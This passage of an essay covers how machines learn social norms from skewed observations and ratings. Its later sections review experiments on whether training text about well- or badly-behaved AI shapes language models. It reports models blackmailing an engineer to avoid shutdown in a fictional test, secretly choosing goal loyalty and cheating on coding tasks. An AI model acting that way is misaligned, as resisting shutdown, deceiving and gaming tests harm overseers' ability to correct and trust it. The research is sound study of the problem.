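The researchers also tried a group in which 80 per cent of players were selfish and 20 per cent altruistic. Over 20 runs, the assistant became selfish in about 80 per cent and altruistic in about 20 per cent. The 20 assistants together resembled the group, but anyone who dealt with only one of them would get either a selfish assistant or an altruistic one. Because the assistants matched the players they observed, any skew in the observations would also carry over. If selfish players were 10 per cent of a community but 36 per cent of the players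 in the records, one would expect more than a third of the assistants to become selfish.

In another test, the assistant learned a selfish policy from games about dollars and then had to divide grams of medicine. Its offers became much more generous, moving towards the altruistic policy that the researchers had given it as a starting point. Fränken and colleagues describe this as poor generalisation. People may well share medicine differently from money, so the generosity was not necessarily a mistake. But the assistant hadn't learned it from the players, because it had never seen them divide medicine. Its behaviour depended instead on the starting policy, which its designers had chosen arbitrarily.

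### Options that people never considered

A learner that sees a fair sample of what people do can still be wrong about which options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shop that sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. This differs from an error in the assumed model of how people choose, because the shopper may choose perfectly well among the packs they notice.

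Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the flashy pack is worth 1 point more to the shopper than the plain one or 1 point less. Under the noisy-choice model with β at 1, a shopper who compared the packs would buy the flashy one 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 27 per cent in the second. After one purchase the robot is 73 per cent sure that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, and after three it is 95 per cent sure. It should still be at 50 per cent, because a shopper who sees only the flashy pack will buy it whichever pack they prefer.

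Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid worlds containing lava. A simulated person picked the best route they knew of, and a robot inferred their values from it using a different list of possible routes. Regret is the reward that the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options. These are the results for three kinds of error, with 24 trials of each:

| Who knew the best route | What else differed | Average regret | Largest regret |
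|---|---|---|---|
| Person and robot | Each also knew routes that the other did not | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| Only the robot | The robot also knew all of the person's routes | 0.228 | 1.6 |
| Only the robot | The robot didn't know some of the person's routes | 2.059 | 24.7 |

Median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the robot usually acted as well as it would have with the right list. The rare disasters in the last row happened when a person had only bad options. For example, a person might know only two long routes through lava and take the one with slightly less. The robot doesn't know about the other long route, but it knows several short ones with little lava. To the robot, the person seems to have chosen the worst route available, so it concludes that the person likes lava and long routes.

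Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards giving the robot a long list of options, because it is then less likely to miss the even worse option that the person avoided. But the robot in the peanut example went wrong because its list was too long. A longer list reduces the risk of a very large error but makes smaller errors more likely. The researchers also suggest that the robot check its list with the person. In the peanut example, asking "Did you see the cheaper pack?" would tell the robot whether that pack belonged on its list.

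### Learning from people who often get it wrong

If the people in a sample vary in skill, a learner could try to work out who is good and copy them. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, do this without knowing anyone's skill in advance. They treat each demonstrator's record as a mixture of good and poor behaviour:

ρᵢ = αᵢ · ρ_good + (1 − αᵢ) · ρ_poor

Here ρᵢ describes how often each action in each situation appears in demonstrator *i*'s record, and αᵢ is the share that comes from good behaviour. The system learns to guess which demonstrator an action came from. Actions typical of only some demonstrators help it infer which behaviour belongs together. It alternates between scoring actions and re-estimating each demonstrator's α, then trains an agent to choose high-scoring actions. In simulated movement tasks, this worked about as well as training on only the good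 demonstrations, even when every demonstrator's α was between 0.05 and 0.15.

The system can't tell from the demonstrations alone which demonstrators are better. Suppose one driver stops at a certain junction 80 per cent of the time and another stops 30 per cent of the time. These records fit equally well whether stopping is right and the first driver is better, or driving through is right and the second is better. Pan and colleagues therefore have to ask an expert about at least one action.

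In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) instead require a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. They keep every reward function that fits all the limits. Suppose putting a wrapper in the park's bin is worth *w* points to the community, walking to the bin subtracts 2 points, and dropping the wrapper scores 0. One visitor always drops wrappers, and we are told this is at most 3 points worse than the best option, so *w* − 2 can't exceed 3. Another always uses the bin, and we are told this is at most 1 point worse than the best option, so 2 − *w* can't exceed 1. Together these limits put *w* between 1 and 5.

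Seeing a hundred more visitors drop wrappers would not change that range if the limit stayed the same, so the approach of Kim and colleagues also protects against the visibility fault. By contrast, they point out, methods based on likelihood tend to give high rewards to whatever people do most often. But a wrong limit can exclude the true value of *w*. If *w* is really 4, dropping a wrapper is 2 points worse than using the bin, and a limit of 1 point would leave only values up to 3.

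Both methods suit driving better than queueing. A driving instructor can judge who drives well without knowing what most drivers do, but a customer who doesn't ask who was last at the counter may be rude, new in town or from a group with another custom. Pan and colleagues assume that all demonstrators share one good and one poor pattern of behaviour. If their method were applied to two groups with different customs, it could treat one group's norm as incompetence.

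### Weights, subgroups and questions

If the robot knows which groups its sample contains, it can estimate each group's behaviour separately and then weight the estimates by each group's share of all park users. For example, 80 per cent of the visitors it sees might be teenagers, of whom 30 per cent litter, and 20 per cent might be adults, of whom 5 per cent litter. The overall rate in its sample would be 25 per cent. If teenagers make up only 20 per cent of all park users, the correct rate is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5, or 10 per cent.

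To correct for a sample skewed by age, the robot needs to know how many people of each age use the park. It also has to assume that the teenagers it sees are typical of teenagers in the park. An algorithm that clusters people by behaviour may find groups nobody had labelled, but it can't estimate their size in the community from a skewed sample. Keeping the groups apart also avoids averaging two different norms.

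Modelling the selection directly, as in the litter calculation, requires a visibility rate for each kind of act. Reddit's records provide one for toxic posting because they include every account, even those most readers never come across. Few parks or care homes have comparable records. A rate measured for litter may also be wrong for dogs off the lead, which are easier to see.

A sample is harder to correct when some situations never occur in it. Reweighting the observations would not have helped the assistant that had never seen anyone divide medicine. Someone has to know that medicine will come up, and then either record people sharing it or ask them about it.

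Correcting for the effect of being watched requires evidence that doesn't depend on watching people, such as the weight of the litter that staff collect after closing time. If the robot sees almost nobody drop anything but the staff fill ten bags a day, either people litter more when it isn't there or it is missing a lot of littering. Hidden cameras would distinguish these explanations, though many visitors would object to them. Even 18-month-olds adjust to an audience. The toddlers held back from a disapproved act only while the angry adult could see them.

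Asking a targeted question is often the easiest remedy, as with the peanuts and the junction. It works only if the learner or its designers recognise what the observations leave open, and can find somebody who knows the answer and is willing to give it. The robot with 10,000 records and a narrow margin of error, for example, has nothing in those records to indicate that it should ask about visibility.

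### Raters are a sample too

Ratings avoid some of these faults. If every rater judges the same clips of people using the park, the choice of clips doesn't depend on a dropped wrapper being easier to notice than a binned one. Designers can also pick raters at random from the community and keep track of who refuses, which nobody can do with passers-by. If they instead recruit raters who are cheap, available or fluent in the designers' language, those raters may differ from the community as much as morning dog walkers differ from everyone who uses the park. The clips also show only situations that the designers thought of.

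Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, describe a company in western Europe that asks local people which norms a receptionist robot should uphold. If the group is mostly Christian or irreligious, it may decide that the robot should ask visitors to uncover their faces, which would offend some Muslim women. Asking more people from the same backgrounds would only make the company more confident in the rule. Even a representative group can override a minority if the company follows the majority.

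Coggins and Steinert also argue that pluralistic ignorance affects robots that learn from stated preferences as well as those that learn by watching. People may endorse an unpopular norm in a survey because they think everyone else supports it. A robot trained on the survey answers would then uphold the norm, and people who privately dislike it would take the robot's behaviour as further evidence that they are alone in disliking it.

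This risk depends a good deal on what designers ask raters. The Saudi men seem to have answered honestly about their own views, but they were badly wrong about other men's. If designers ask a rater "Is this acceptable to people here?", the rater may therefore pass on a misperception. The same rater's answer to "Do you mind this?" would help to correct it. Answers to the first question still help to predict how people will behave in public.

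## Language models and written accounts of behaviour

A language model can also answer the question "Is this acceptable to people here?", although it has never observed people directly. Most of its knowledge of norms comes from text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it processes a vast number of documents and learns to predict how each one continues. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* points out that accurate prediction requires learning to simulate the people and characters in those documents.

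Suppose a care worker writes on a forum that she walked in on a resident without knocking. To predict the replies well, a language model has to have learned that other carers will object, and roughly how strongly. The post describes behaviour and the replies evaluate it, so the thread contains both kinds of third-party evidence. The model learns from this evidence before post-training, which uses sample answers and ratings of the model's own answers to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

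### How reading differs from watching

Text mostly records behaviour that somebody thought worth mentioning, so it has the same kind of sampling bias as social media. Someone who spends a day in a care home sees people knock on doors hundreds of times, but hardly anyone writes "I knocked and went in". Much text is also fiction, so a model has to infer from context whether a page describes what people do or what makes a good plot. A reader of detective novels, for example, encounters far more murderers than a police officer does.

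Text also mixes report with judgement. A writer who says "She barged in" describes an entrance and condemns it, without showing whether anyone in the room minded. But writers often give reasons that an observer would have to guess. The nurse's frown at the temp could have been about the missing knock or the outdoor shoes, whereas a written complaint would normally name the offence.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

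Language models learn a great deal about norms from written accounts of behaviour. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that language models predict how Americans judge everyday behaviour better than most individual people. Wynn and colleagues invented their writing norms partly so that a model could not recall them from its pretraining.

Models are much less accurate about how norms differ between places, according to Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 15 everyday behaviours, such as kissing and reading a newspaper, in each of 10 situations. They asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to predict each society's average ratings. The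 predicted differences between societies were on average less than half as large as those in the survey. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

The models did best on kissing and flirting, and worst on ordinary acts such as talking and reading a newspaper. They were most accurate for behaviour that survey respondents often called vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgarity. This would make sense for models that learn from text, since a travel guide is more likely to warn about kissing in public than about reading a newspaper. But the researchers did not measure how often people write about each behaviour.

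When the question named no society, three of the four models gave answers closer to their own estimates for the United States than to their estimates for any other society. For the fourth model, the United States came second. The answers were less close to Americans' surveyed norms. In a ranking of societies by how closely their surveyed norms matched these answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model.

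The models may have learned more than their answers showed. Asking in the local language improved their accuracy modestly, though no model's answers reflected the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. Predicting what people approve of is also different from acting on it. To find out whether written accounts of conduct change a model's own conduct, researchers have to vary the text. They have done this most directly with accounts of AI systems.

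### Accounts of well and badly behaved AI

Pretraining text contains many stories about machines that deceive people or resist being switched off, and many articles warning that real ones might. Some researchers worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model behaves badly because it has learned from such accounts that this is how AI systems behave. The sign about past thieves in the petrified forest raised a similar worry, that visitors who read about the thefts would steal too. The accounts of AI are a borderline case of third-party observation, since they describe other systems, many of them imaginary, but developers later tell the model that it is an AI assistant too.

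In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The models differed only in their training text about AI. The researchers removed most of this text for one model. For two others, they added artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. Each document described an AI in a tempting situation, what it chose and why. The AIs chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

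The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The bad answer always had some advantage for an AI, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the bad answer, averaged over eight ways of presenting the question. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents to match them.

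| What the model read about AI | Score on questions with matching documents | Score on questions without |
|---|---|---|
| The usual text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| The usual text, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| The usual text, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would score 50 per cent, so a score of 45 per cent is not evidence of a strong inclination to misbehave. The low scores in the last row are more informative, since a model can get them only by consistently preferring the good option. Accounts of bad behaviour had a small effect on the matched questions and none on the others.

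Adding good examples also helped much more than removing text about AI. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it. A model trained on almost no text about AI has no such examples to learn from, just as someone who watched the nurse's 20 trips would learn little about a side room she never had reason to enter.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which used about two million sample conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on accounts of well-behaved AI scored 9 per cent on the matched questions, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on the usual text, so the benefit of the good examples survived. The model trained on accounts of badly behaved AI now also scored better than the one trained on the usual text, so the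 harm from those accounts had not lasted. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Some of the harm did last in further models that were given such accounts only near the end of base training.

Choosing between two written options is closer to saying what an AI ought to do than to doing it, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small for more realistic tests. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Alignment Pretraining* also suspected that much of the effect came from the documents' similarity to the questions. The results on the textbook questions are partial evidence against this, since no documents matched those questions, but they had the same format as the others and covered the same kinds of temptation.

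### OpenAI's test with a larger model

In March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues published a more demanding test in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* They started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's commercial reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the earlier study's documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. Such a stage between pretraining and post-training is called midtraining. They then trained all three copies on mathematics, coding and other reasoning by reinforcement learning, without any safety training that might have hidden the documents' effects.

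On the two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, with the one given text about well-behaved AI doing best. The differences between copies were smaller than in the earlier study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The researchers also ran seven chat tests, including one based on real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception. The two copies that had read documents got similar results on five of the tests. On the other two, reading about well-behaved AI led to less blackmail in a fictional scenario, while reading about badly behaved AI led to better answers on a test of concern for human well-being. Both copies did at least as well on every chat test as the copy that had read neither kind of document.

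In the last set of tests, the models acted as agents, carrying out tasks instead of just answering. Some tasks gave them a chance to break rules secretly, and some coding problems could be passed only by cheating. The three copies' average results on these tests did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make the subject of AI misconduct more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. This would explain why both kinds sometimes helped, and would mean that the model was not copying the conduct it had read about.

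### Why the two studies differ

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
| Added text | About 5.5 billion tokens throughout training, or 500 million near the end | About 340 million tokens after pretraining |
| Later training | Sample conversations and pairs of answers, some about safety | Reasoning practice, with no safety training |
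| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, then chat and agent tests |

The choice of test explains most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies. In OpenAI's experiment, the three copies differed on the two-option questions but hardly differed when tested as agents. The same copies took both tests, so the model, the amount of text and the later training cannot explain that contrast. Tice and colleagues ran no agent tests, and might have found no difference if they had. On the questions that both teams used, they found effects in the same direction.

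The reason for the smaller effect on those questions at OpenAI is less clear. The 340 million tokens of new text may have been too few to change the model's expectations. Its answers were also much better to begin with, which left less room for improvement. Timing alone probably doesn't explain the difference. When Tice and colleagues compared models after post-training, their documents had worked nearly as well when added only at the very end of base training (a score of 15.2 per cent) as when included throughout (13.2 per cent). Early exposure may still matter if the later training is more intensive. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites research in which what models learned earlier was more resistant to later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples).

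### Whether later training outweighs depictions

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argued in 2025, before either study, that these depictions matter little. The group had a stake in the question, because critics had said that its scenario about dangerous AI, *AI 2027*, might help bring such AI about. It argued that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. Claude, for instance, mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be and not like a robot from a film. The group also expected practice on hard problems to take up a growing share of the computing power used in training. It thought this would give such practice more influence on values, but admitted that it had no formal argument for this.

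OpenAI's results support this argument. Scores on every chat test except the blackmail scenario improved during reinforcement learning, which affected them more than the documents did. Tice and colleagues' results are mixed. After identical post-training, a gap of 25 percentage points remained between the model trained on good examples and the one trained on the usual text, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that earlier training text matters little. But the accounts of bad behaviour, which the critics feared, did lasting harm on this measure only when the models were trained on them late in training. The models' post-training also included none of the reinforcement learning that the AI Futures Project expected to matter most.

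Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a small amount of later training can override what a model has read. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, and had a model read 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules. The model then trained on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair choice and the cheapest choice later differed, it followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. They repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2 per cent) replaced by ones in which the clerk broke the charter to choose the cheapest crew. The model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time.

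In conversation, the second model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as the first, but what it said about fair rules did not match what it did. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, but the same pattern appeared in three models of different sizes.

The AI Futures Project also called its own writing "a drop in the ocean". This is reasonable for one scenario, since Tice and colleagues added about 500 million tokens even when they did so only near the end of training. But removing most text about AI lowered the score from 45 to 31 per cent before post-training, so ordinary writing about AI, taken together, had some harmful effect.

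Depictions may matter most in situations that post-training does not cover. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the relevant post-training had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the test the model worked alone with access to email. The researchers concluded that the model had fallen back on what it expected an AI in such a story to do. The model misbehaved more in a related test when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation, but the researchers have not traced the behaviour to particular texts. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies self-fulfilling misalignment, says it is still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

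### Training on stories of good conduct

The AI Futures Project pointed out that if bad examples can do harm, good ones should help. Anthropic tried this with documents about its constitution, which states how it wants Claude to behave, and with fictional stories about AIs that follow it. Together, the documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The improvement from the documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

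This seems to contradict OpenAI's result, because Anthropic's model was acting as an agent. But Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in subjects like mathematics. Anthropic's documents also explained at length the character Claude should have. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know which features of the stories matter, and that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work.

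Their other experiments suggest that reasons are important. They trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists temptations much like those in the test, and its rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the transcripts also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Text has an advantage over watching here, because a writer can explain why someone resisted a temptation, which an observer usually doesn't learn.

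Descriptions seem to work best when combined with examples of the model itself behaving well. In another experiment, Anthropic trained two open models on documents about a set of principles and then on conversations that followed those principles. Misconduct fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in the other, and neither kind of training alone reduced it nearly as much. Baines and colleagues found a weaker effect for rules that appeared only in the documents. Their largest model followed such rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had not been trained on documents about them. The benefit shrank when the documents described the rules without showing anyone applying them.

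Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports similar difficulties with Gemini 3 Flash. Training on documents about a Gemini with good traits helped on most tests but not all, and training on sample conversations was more reliable. Early versions of the model could list the traits without showing them in conversation. The sample conversations could also teach the wrong lesson. The team collected many examples of the model asking for clarification of vague requests, and it began to ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?". Each example was sensible, but too few showed the model simply answering a clear request.

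### Frequency and resemblance

A language model can be influenced more by some characters than by others, even when their behaviour appears equally often in its training text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained a model on short stories about people. In some, a polite and helpful character started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something. In an equal number, a dismissive character reacted to the same words by talking about crows. The researchers also swapped the two habits, in case one was easier to learn. After training, the model showed the helpful character's habit in about 50 per cent of ordinary conversations where a user told it not to do something, and the dismissive character's in about 10 per cent.

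The model had learned both habits. When it was instructed to be dismissive, it mostly showed the dismissive character's habit instead. Like the children who saw the attacker punished, it had learned more than it displayed. Which habit appears seems to depend on how much the character resembles the assistant, sometimes in unexpected ways. In stories that differed only in the university named on a character's mug or sweatshirt, the model adopted the habits of characters from elite universities 49.6 per cent of the time and those of characters from other universities 21.7 per cent of the time.

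The frequency of a behaviour still has some effect. In another experiment, a model read 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helpful character giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. It gave rude users harmful advice more often when it had read more such stories. A rare behaviour can therefore influence a model if the character seems enough like the assistant.

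The stories influenced a model's choices even when they conveyed an attitude only through body language. After training on stories in which characters gave good advice about spreadsheets but their body language suggested that they disliked the work, the model chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 16 per cent of the time. It chose them 43 per cent of the time after neutral stories, and 66 per cent after stories in which the body language suggested enjoyment.

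These experiments used thousands of similar stories late in training, which probably had a stronger effect than the same stories would have if scattered through pretraining. To learn whether models pick up human norms in the same way, researchers would have to vary how often pretraining text shows people following a norm and who those people are. They would then have to test both what the model does and what it predicts others will approve of.
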